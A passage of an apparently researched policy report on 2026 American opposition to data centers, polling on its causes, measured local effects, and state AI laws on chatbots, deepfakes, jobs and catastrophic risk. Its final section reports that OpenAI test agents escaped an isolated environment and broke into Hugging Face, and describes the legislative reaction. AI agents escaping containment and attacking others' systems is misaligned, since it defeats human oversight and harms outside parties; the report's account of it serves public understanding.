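Most of that 31-point gap comes from when the projects were announced. Local governments passed nearly all their restrictions in 2026, so 86 of the 110 restricted projects were announced that year and had at most ten months to break ground, while many of the others had years. A regression that compares projects announced in the same month and adjusts for their size reduces the gap to 7.89 points. The 95% interval runs from -16.75 to 1.99, so the data are compatible with a large drop in construction or none.

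Three other problems make the estimate hard to interpret:

- **The match is by county.** A city's moratorium does not bind a project outside the city limits. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but expressly exempted a data center already under review, and the study still counts that project as restricted.
- **The order of events is often unclear or wrong.** Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects. The restriction came first in eight cases, the cancellation came first in ten, and six fell in the same month.
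- **Weak projects may attract restrictions.** A developer with no financing or grid connection moves slowly, which gives a council time to act against a project that would have failed anyway.

Builders had started 17 of 71 projects where the sources recorded some opposition before the restriction, but only one of 39 where they recorded none. The difference remained after adjustment (18.81 points, with an interval from 6.67 to 31.12). Miklian had expected the reverse, that restrictions would work best where residents had organized beforehand. Miklian suggests that residents often organize once a company files for a permit, when a moratorium on new applications comes too late to cover the project. Birmingham's pause, for instance, left two projects already in the permit process under the old rules.

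If that explanation is right, residents who organize against one data center may mainly protect the people who live near the next one. But the numbers are small and depend on which protests were recorded.

### The ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 places in eight states decided 42 questions about data centers. The side favoring restrictions won all 42, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%.

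| Type of question | Questions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding bans, moratoriums or conditions on developers | 26 | All passed |
| Binding permission for a development or arrangement | 6 | All failed |
| Advisory support for restrictions | 3 | All passed |
| Advisory support for development | 7 | All failed |

Miklian matched 38 of the 39 places with results from the 2024 presidential election, and 29 of those had voted for Trump. In Trenton, Ohio, Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote and the restrictive side won 79.7%. In Granville, Ohio, Kamala Harris won 64.7% and the restrictive side won 82.4%.

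These places are not representative of the country, because a question is most likely to reach the ballot where people already care about it. Wilmington, Ohio, accounts for four of the 42 questions. Still, voters refused to endorse development on all seven questions that asked them to. The margins are also close to those in a May Gallup poll, cited by Inside Climate News, in which nearly three-fourths of Americans opposed a data center in their area.

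The results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because someone who fears for their job and someone who dislikes the noise of cooling fans cast the same vote on a rezoning. Neither could use the ballot to ask for a rule on AI. The strictest federal proposal, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill (S. 4214), is unusual in requiring such rules before construction can resume.

### Europe's two sets of rules

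The European Union also regulates AI models and data centers under separate laws, but its AI law, the AI Act of 2024, includes a small rule about energy. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models must document how much energy each model consumes, and they may estimate the figure from the computing used if they don't know it. The Act doesn't limit how much energy a model may use. Companies must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they need not publish it. The rule took effect for new models in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. Most open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

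The EU regulates data center buildings through its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023. Operators must report every year on any data center, whether or not it is used for AI, if its computing equipment draws at least 500 kilowatts, a fortieth of the threshold in New York's June bill. A 2024 regulation requires them to submit figures that include total energy and water use, reused heat and renewable power to a European database, which publishes totals.

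EU legislators added a question about energy to a general law on AI, while most American states had no such law to add to when their legislators wrote bills about energy and land. The European reports may eventually show how much of the power goes to AI, which American officials mostly have to estimate. But neither European duty lets residents refuse a data center, so a town that wants to do so has to rely on national and local planning law.

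## What worries opponents of data centers, and how do the worries compare with measured effects?

By the fall of 2026, polls usually found that more Americans opposed a data center near their homes than supported one. Opponents mostly cited water, electricity and the environment. Some researchers accept those as the actual reasons, while others think many people are really objecting to AI or to the companies behind it.

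### How opposition grew

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48% strongly opposed it, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that share has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

A survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March found only 49% opposed. Much of the gap with Gallup's result probably comes from the answer choices, since almost everyone Gallup reached took a side, while about three in ten of Annenberg's respondents did not. Gallup's question also named AI. In May, a poll of registered voters by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found 38% in favor of a data center near their home and 34% against, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of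 AI backlash* (2026).

Trends are more reliable because each pollster repeats the same question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) shows opposition rising to 61% by June and July, with majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) opposed. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. After the midterms, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* still showed a majority against. In Virginia, 69% of voters were comfortable with a new data center in their community in 2023, but that share had fallen steeply by April 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review.

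People also became more pessimistic about particular effects. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares a Pew Research Center survey of more than 10,000 adults with one from January. The share who called data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%. The share who called them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and the share who called them mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49%.

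### The reasons people give

The worries people report about data centers depend a good deal on which answers the question allows. Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Caltech researchers asked people for their biggest environmental concern (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez 2026, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*). The opinion site Issues & Insights (2026) asked which effect of a nearby data center would worry people most.

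| Survey | Answers | Room to mention AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, April, opponents only, several answers allowed | Strain on resources 50% (water 18%, energy 18%), quality of life 22%, living costs 20%, pollution 16%, negative views of AI 14% | Yes |
| Clark and colleagues, March | Electricity use over 45%, water use 27%, groundwater contamination 12%, noise 5% | No |
| Issues & Insights, July and August | Electricity costs 37%, demand on the grid 21%, noise and environment 14%, water use 13% | Not in the main choices |

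Only one in seven opponents mentioned AI even when free to do so, according to The Washington Times (2026). The University of Virginia's National Security Institute, which has run a series of surveys on data centers since June, got similar answers. Its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that about 65% of 3,200 respondents opposed a local data center. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment", while supporters most often used "jobs", "community" and "future".

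People who write about data centers without a pollster's prompting also concentrate on resources. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, collected 798 Reddit posts and used a language model to sort them by stance. The model labeled 31% against data centers, 12% in favor and the rest neither. It also wrote a short explanation of each label, and the researchers grouped the explanations for the opposing posts into four clusters:

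- **Resources (42.8%):** data centers use scarce water and power at the community's expense.
- **Siting and secrecy (34.2%):** officials and developers make decisions without telling residents.
- **Political opposition (12.8%):** politicians should pause construction, as Bernie Sanders proposed.
- **Accountability (8.2%):** companies collect the benefits and residents pay the costs.

No cluster is about what AI does, but that may partly reflect how the posts were labeled and sampled. One labeling rule counted any post that expressed concern about water, electricity, costs or health as opposition, so a person who worried about water but wanted the project anyway would be counted as an opponent. The search terms were names for the buildings, so the sample left out posts about AI that never mentioned a data center. The finding about secrecy is more informative, because no labeling rule mentions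 secrecy and pollsters rarely offer it as an answer.

### Is it really about AI?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the best evidence that rising alarm about AI did not cause the rise in opposition. Opposition to local data centers grew by 12 points, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to be meaningful. The share who thought the government did too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Heavy AI users were much less likely than people who never used AI to expect it to harm the country (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose local data centers (60% against 64%).

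A steady dislike of AI could still matter, because someone who already distrusted AI in March might have learned by July that a proposed building nearby would run it. Other surveys are less consistent. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey 2026) found that in December 2025, moderate and heavy users of AI were considerably more favorable to data centers than other registered voters. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator, reports that AI's own favorability dropped sharply between December and September. These surveys began in different months and asked different questions, so they do not flatly contradict Annenberg.

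Attitudes to AI seem to help explain who opposes data centers. In a poll for the think tank ITIF, 26% supported a data center in their community and 46% opposed it, the worst result among ten kinds of development, including warehouses and power plants. People who think AI is bad for society were much more opposed than others, according to Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026). They also tend to be pessimistic about other projects, but the gap was far wider for data centers, which a general dislike of construction would not explain.

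*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Virginia researchers tried to isolate the cause of the opposition. They asked 809 adults about a facility within ten miles of home, randomly assigning each person a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. Landfills were the least popular, followed by data centers. People expected data centers to benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants, but to benefit their own town the least of the four. They also rated data center developers the most likely to break promises and hurt a community to get ahead. About a third of those asked about a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those asked about a data center mentioned them, and a fifth of that group was skeptical.

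The institute concludes that people's opinions of a data center are judgments of the AI industry. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that people distrust the developers and expect little in return. A data center differs from a warehouse in its power use, workforce and connection to AI, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the AI connection. Each group also had only about 200 people. A better test would describe the same building to everyone, but tell half that it will train AI and the other half that it will store hospital records.

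Organizers and focus groups also point to distrust. Kerwin Olson of Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition complained to Fortune (2025) about secrecy agreements and closed-door negotiations. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026), a memo for the centrist group Third Way, reports on an online focus group of 100 swing voters and attributes the opposition more to anger at corporations and government than to feelings about AI. One participant dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "selling his own medicine". The memo concedes that 100 people cannot represent the country, but their responses are a reminder that people can distrust a technology company for reasons that predate AI.

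In a Milltown Partners poll, only 8% of data center opponents knew of one near their home. Milltown Partners takes this as a sign that the real concerns are AI, large technology companies and economic fairness. That inference is weak, because most people who fight a proposed building do so before it exists, and most Americans have no data center nearby, whether or not they oppose them. In the same poll, 67% cited rising energy bills (Fortune, 2026), more than the 59% who said corporations would take most of AI's gains.

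The strongest claim about AI's role in this opposition comes from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June poll in which 57% of likely voters would keep out a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38% would keep out one with "safety guardrails". But telling people that a facility has no rules may itself frighten them, and other protections also soften opposition. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums fell when companies committed to pay their electricity costs and limit local harm. To show that AI rules matter in particular, the institute would have to compare them with equally reassuring promises about noise or bills.

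Together, the surveys suggest that dislike of AI and distrust of its owners make some people more willing to oppose a data center, but that something else caused most of the rise in opposition in 2026. News coverage of local disputes is a plausible cause. Campaign advertising probably came too late to explain the summer polls, but it may have helped opposition grow in the fall.

### Why a question about a building gets answers about a building

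People often cannot say accurately what influenced them. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position. They gave plausible reasons instead, such as the quality of the fabric.

Water and electricity are good reasons to oppose a data center. People asked about a nearby building will think first about its local effects, even if an article about AI and jobs first made them uneasy. Residents who have been to a zoning hearing will also have learned which objections officials can act on. Two years of campaigns and news stories connecting data centers with utility bills and water make people more likely to give these reasons. Polls add to this when they offer only physical concerns as answers.

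But the physical worries are more than a pretext for worries about AI. In Gallup's survey, 78% of people who worried about the environment opposed data centers, compared with 52% of those who did not. Most of the people who worried about the environment had presumably done so before they heard of data centers. The gap was much smaller between people who were generally concerned about the cost and supply of energy and those who were not (73% against 65%).

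The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a Harvard survey from November 2025 that reached a similar result. People who expected data centers to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected higher prices. About half of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. This result is a little circular, because expecting a data center to make local life worse is close to not wanting one. The survey's designer, Stephen Ansolabehere, concluded that people judge data centers much as they judge other large projects, the opposite of the University of Virginia's conclusion. Opinion had worsened a great deal between the two surveys, so both conclusions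 could have been right at the time.

The UVA National Security Institute asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which suggests that many people think a company could compensate them for the harm. But 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Some of them may object to AI on principle, while others may be attached to where they live or may not have meant the figure seriously.

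### Household bills

Opponents mostly overstate how much data centers have already raised electric bills, but their worry about future increases is reasonable in regions where power is scarce. Whether a data center raises other people's bills depends on how much spare capacity the grid has. A utility spreads the fixed cost of its plants and lines over all its sales, so if it has capacity to spare, a new customer that pays its share of those costs can lower everyone else's rates. If it doesn't, it has to build new plants and lines, which cost more than the old ones did.

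Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices from 2019 to 2024 tended to rise less in the states where demand grew fastest. JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditor, found in 2024 that data centers in the state were paying the cost of serving them, but warned that this might not last. It estimated that by 2040 the growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to the bill of a typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility.

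The second situation already exists in PJM, the grid region that runs from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. For the year that began in June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction, about 63% of the total. One estimate put the resulting increase in a typical household's bill at about $18 a month in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio. The monitor's figure includes data centers that developers had not yet built, so customers were paying partly for demand that was only forecast.

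Transmission lines add another cost, which regulators can easily overlook. The Union of Concerned Scientists identified 130 projects that PJM utilities in seven states had approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centers, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The group put their cost at more than $4 billion, and under the usual rules utilities spread such costs across all their customers. The group campaigns for clean energy and against these rules, but the projects appear in the utilities' own filings.

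Special rates can shift much of this cost back to data centers. After Ohio regulators made large data centers pay for most of the power they reserved, requests to AEP's Ohio utility fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. Without the rule, the utility might have planned power plants and lines for projects that would never be built. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities projected in 2025 that growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average cost of generating electricity by 8% nationally by 2030, and by more than 25% in central and northern Virginia.

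### Water

Nationally, the worry about water is much larger than the measured effect, since data centers and the plants that power them account for less than 1% of water consumption. Large numbers given without context make the effect sound bigger. Tech Policy Press cites a forecast that data centers could consume as much water as 10 million Americans by 2030. That is about 3% of the population, and the forecast includes the water that power plants use but compares the total only with household use.

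Comparisons don't seem to change people's minds, however. Clark and Halsey told their respondents that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons in July 2022 while training an AI model, or about 370,000 gallons a day, three times the median for Cooley and Shimabuku's 65 sites. They also told a random third that the total would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Opposition stayed above 60% with or without the comparison.

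In the Phoenix area, the worry about data centers' water use has been unfounded so far. The area is a desert with a shrinking supply from the Colorado River, and data centers are multiplying there. Estimates of their direct water use in 2025 range from 385 million to 905 million gallons. The higher figure is about 0.12% of the water used in Maricopa County, where golf courses use some 29 billion gallons. If developers build everything they have planned, the sustainability group Ceres expects direct use to reach 3.7 billion gallons a year, or about half a percent of the county's present total. Golf courses can use recycled water more easily than many data centers can, and these figures leave out the water used to generate the data centers' electricity. Even so, the region could save far more water on farms and lawns than in data centers.

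Data centers can use a large share of a small town's water. In The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000 people, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. When journalists asked for the figure that year, the city went to court to keep it secret and released it only after a settlement. Until then, residents could not tell whether to worry, and the secrecy gave them a reason to assume the worst.

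Amazon withdrew from Project Blue, a planned data center near Tucson, because of local objections to its water use, according to Clark and Halsey. The developer then proposed cooling the site with air, which uses less water but more power.

### Air pollution and the Memphis turbines

Air pollution worries fewer people than water does, but it may be the more serious local problem where a data center generates its own power from gas. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, and fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. The amount that reaches neighbors depends mainly on the number of turbines and their pollution controls.

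In Memphis, the worry about air pollution was well founded. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center used aerial photographs to count 35 turbines at xAI's site, which had no air permit for them. It estimated they could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, probably more than any other industrial site in the city. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data to measure nitrogen dioxide nearby and found peak levels 79% higher than before the site opened. The city's air tests found no pollutant at a dangerous level but did not measure ozone, which was already a problem in Memphis. In July 2025, the county permitted 15 turbines with pollution controls and a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In January 2026, the EPA confirmed that turbines like these need permits even if a company calls them temporary.

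The residents were right that the site was a large new source of pollution operating without a permit, and their pressure probably helped bring about the limit. This evidence doesn't show how many people the turbines made ill, which would take years of health records to establish.

Data centers that buy power from the grid usually generate their own only in emergencies, with diesel generators. Companies test these regularly but seldom run them for long. JLARC found that data centers produced less than 4% of the nitrogen oxides in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of them. Neighbors there have much less to fear from air pollution than neighbors in Memphis, unless grid shortages lead companies to run the diesel generators more often.

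### Noise

Unlike water, noise is a minor worry in national surveys, but it can be severe for a small number of people. Sound from a single source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a hum that is loud in a backyard 300 feet away may be inaudible at a mile. JLARC found that about a third of Virginia's data centers were near homes.

*AI's Physical Footprint*, from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes low-frequency noise from data centers in Virginia as a health risk. Research links long exposure to traffic and aircraft noise to poor sleep and heart disease, but few studies have followed people who live beside data centers. The EPA has long used an outdoor average of 55 decibels as the level that protects people from annoyance, and the World Health Organization recommends less than 40 at night, but there is no national set of noise measurements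 at data centers to compare with these levels.

Standard measurements may also understate the noise. Most ordinances use a scale that gives little weight to low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them. A deep hum can therefore meet the legal limit and still be noticeable in a bedroom, since walls block higher sounds more effectively. In the Great Oak neighborhood of Prince William County, Virginia, residents complained for months about the fans on Amazon's buildings before the company altered them. Developers can fix most noise with quieter fans, barriers or more distance from homes, and all three are cheaper before construction.

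### Carbon emissions

Emissions are the hardest effect to match with a worry, because people who say "the environment" may mean the climate or a local creek. A 2024 study led by Harvard researchers attributed about 105 million tons of carbon dioxide a year to American data centers, roughly 2% of the national total. Because many data centers are in places that burn a lot of coal and gas, each unit of their electricity produced 48% more carbon than the national average. Running the same computers in Washington State, which has many hydroelectric dams, would produce far less.

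Worldwide the share is smaller. The IEA estimated in 2025 that generating electricity for data centers produced about 180 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, around half a percent of emissions from burning fuel. Koyama and colleagues repeat a much higher projection in their introduction, that data centers would produce 3.2% of global emissions in 2025 and 14% by 2040. Because the coal industry overestimated the internet's electricity use in 1999, the assumptions behind a projection like this deserve a careful look before anyone cites it at a hearing.

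The growth in emissions is a better reason for concern than the present total. The Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State researchers projected that data centers and cryptocurrency mining could make emissions from American power plants 30% higher in 2030 than they would otherwise be. That would undo much of the reduction that came from closing coal plants. The outcome depends on whether companies build new clean power or keep old plants open, and on how clean the grid is in the states where they build data centers.

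## Which other AI risks found a group to press them, and which did not?

A zoning board can do nothing about a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself, or about a fake nude picture of a classmate, so people with those complaints needed other groups and other laws. Some found them much faster than others.

Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 state AI laws from 2025 and 109 from 2026 by July 1. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* gives only 20 that legislatures passed in 2025, because it covers only bills that could affect how private companies build and use AI. The figures below come from several trackers that differ in what they include, so they are a better guide to how the risks rank than to the exact gaps between them.

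### Children and chatbots

Companion chatbots were the most active subject in state AI law in 2026. Brennen counted 14 new laws by July 1, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Most of the new laws require companies to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to deal with talk of self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Republican bills more often add strict age checks and parental oversight.

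The groups behind these laws predate the chatbots. Common Sense Media began in 2003 by reviewing films and television for parents, and had already campaigned about social media for years. Its argument that companies exploit children's trust resembles the one Montgomery and Chester made about websites in the 1990s. In 2025 it sponsored a California bill to keep minors away from many companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in October and signed a milder one. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure, OpenAI proposed a rival, and in January 2026 the two agreed on a joint version.

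The campaign also had victims whom nobody could blame. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after months of conversations with a chatbot, lobbied for the California law. In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine went before Congress after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts their claim that ChatGPT encouraged him and offered to write his suicide note. In Stone's terms, each family could tell a story about one product and one company.

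Officials could also act before any chatbot law existed, because state attorneys general have long had the power to sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and gives adults dangerous advice, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

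Federal politics also helped. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted those on child safety, which Brennen suggests may have reassured some legislators, though the subject would have drawn attention anyway. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a House committee approved a package that would require chatbots to impose a break after three hours of continuous use.

### Sexual deepfakes

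Campaigners against "revenge porn" had spent more than a decade persuading states to punish people who share real intimate pictures without consent. Nearly every state had such a law by 2025, so legislators could often extend it to AI fakes by adding a few words.

Congress acted too, which it rarely does on AI. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a victim asks. Only two House members voted against it. Melania Trump endorsed it, and Woolf quotes an AI policy advocate who called it "pretty unobjectionably good". But the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a leading group in the older campaign, objected to the removal rule, fearing that people would abuse it to censor lawful material.

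Ballotpedia's tracker listed 47 states with some kind of deepfake law by mid-2025. That count includes laws on political deepfakes, which courts have treated more skeptically because they restrict political speech.

### Job loss

Unions took up AI's effect on jobs early, and contracts have been their best tool. After their 2023 strikes, Hollywood writers won a rule that studios cannot make them use AI, and actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and be paid for them. Casino workers in Las Vegas won severance pay for workers who lose their jobs to new technology. These clauses protect only workers under those contracts, and about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union.

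Legislators have mostly asked for information about layoffs. In March 2025 New York added a question about AI and automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs. None of the employers that filed in the first few months said that AI or automation had played a part. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. Reporting bills are easier to support because a legislator can vote for one without deciding whether the government should prevent layoffs.

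California's unions wanted more, and backed a 2025 bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline or fire people. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill dealt with AI used to manage workers, and even if it had become law, employers could still have replaced their workers with AI.

Licensed professions have done better. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, with the support of the state's social workers. Unlike most office workers, therapists already had a licensing board that decides who may practice.

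Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), dated August 3, marks employment "N/A" in its opening list. Some states have laws on AI at work, and Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) treats employment as one of its three main subjects. But the best-known laws, such as one in force in Illinois since January 2026, deal with discrimination in hiring and firing.

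The small number of laws may partly reflect uncertainty about how much job loss AI had caused. In 2025 Stanford researchers found that employment had fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Yale researchers found no clear disruption in the overall mix of jobs. A legislator could reasonably have doubted that there was yet enough job loss to need a law, and a union could have answered that it would be better to prepare before the losses came.

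### Privacy, copyright and discrimination

Since California passed its general privacy law in 2018, 19 more states have followed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Hashed & Salted* (May 2026). Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) lists Oklahoma and Alabama as this year's additions. Privacy campaigners are weaker than the total suggests. California's legislature passed its law to head off a ballot petition paid for by Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer. Many later laws leave enforcement to the attorney general and follow a Virginia model that Amazon helped to shape. None of the state laws is mainly about AI, though most let people refuse some kinds of automated profiling. A federal privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, is at an early stage.

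Children would again get more protection under Michigan's chatbot bill, which has passed one chamber. It would limit the data that companies collect from minors and their use of that data for training.

Copyright has perhaps the best-organized constituency of any risk in this section, including authors, publishers, record companies and newspapers, yet it has produced almost no new legislation. These groups had less need of it because federal copyright law already lets them sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, although the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Federal law also displaces most state copyright rules, so states have regulated related issues instead. California makes developers publish information about their training data, and its 2026 laws cover digital replicas of people, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA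 Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

An established group is not always enough. Civil rights organizations are much older than the AI industry and had campaigned for years against discriminatory software, but Brennen reports a "near total collapse" of broad laws on the subject in 2026. Colorado cut back the leading one of these laws after long opposition from business. The campaign also had few victims as visible as the Raine family.

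### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

State laws on catastrophic risk began with a defeat. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill by Senator Scott Wiener, and Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's narrower replacement, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), such a company must:

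- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new model before releasing it;
- send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, usually every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent;
- let employees report dangers without retaliation.

A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law defines a catastrophe much as the FRONTIER Act later did.

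New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires a published safety plan and incident reports, but the reports are due within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) notes that the act lacks California's whistleblower protections.

Both laws are weaker than the bills their supporters started with.

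| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A way to shut the model down | Required | None | None |
| Outside audit | Required | Company discloses whether it used one | In an early version, then cut |
| Ban on releasing the most dangerous models | Included | None | Passed by the legislature, absent from the final law |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours |

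Wiener added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but the bill passed without it. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed everywhere, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that the bill required little beyond the companies' voluntary promises. Neither law lets a state official stop the release of a model.

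### A small constituency

The three sponsors of SB 53 were Encode, a youth group that works on AI; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power. The legislature's analysis lists 48 supporters, while the June 2026 letter against data centers had more than 520. About 20 of the 48 work mainly on AI, and most of those are small research or advocacy groups. One of them, the Center for AI Policy, closed in 2025.

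The list also includes organizations with large memberships, among them the state labor federation, the service employees' union, a council of iron workers and the California Democratic Party. Their support probably mattered in Sacramento, but people join them for reasons other than catastrophic risk, and a union that loses on AI safety can return to its work on wages.

The opponents on record were eight business associations, including TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce. In August 2025, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two political committees that would oppose critics of AI in the midterms, according to Woolf.

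A few specialists got as far as they did partly because Newsom had appointed a panel of experts after his 2024 veto. The panel's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener built the new bill on that report, which made it awkward for Newsom to reject. Anthropic also endorsed the bill.

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law modeled on California's and New York's (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It goes further by requiring yearly outside audits from 2028, a provision the other two states had dropped. OpenAI had opposed earlier state bills but supported this one, reasoning that a few large states could set a national standard, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). A constituency this small seems to need support from at least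 one large company or a governor who wants a law.

Having only three laws is also less of a failure than it seems. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be large enough to be subject to SB 53's full duties, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so one state's law can affect most of the industry's activity.

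### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and spent two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For years, specialists had warned about AI systems acting outside human control, but they had not had an example this clear. If a dramatic event can lead to new laws without an organized group pressing for them, this one should have.

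Congress reacted quickly but passed nothing. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). By mid-September Congress still had no consensus, and Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

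News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on September 28 that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs. Two months after AI agents had attacked another company, Congress was closer to passing a law on household power bills than one on loss of control. Senator Heinrich's objection then stopped the electricity measure.

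The Senate held a hearing on September 30, described in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Senator Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that existing law on negligence and unfair practices might already apply, but that Congress should write something clearer. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from different parties, both worried that China would not slow down if the United States did, an objection that a ratepayer advocate never has to answer at a utility commission.

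Older organizations had begun to take an interest. The Brennan Center, best known for its work on voting rights, published Toh (2026), *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. It asked for no money, only a court order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

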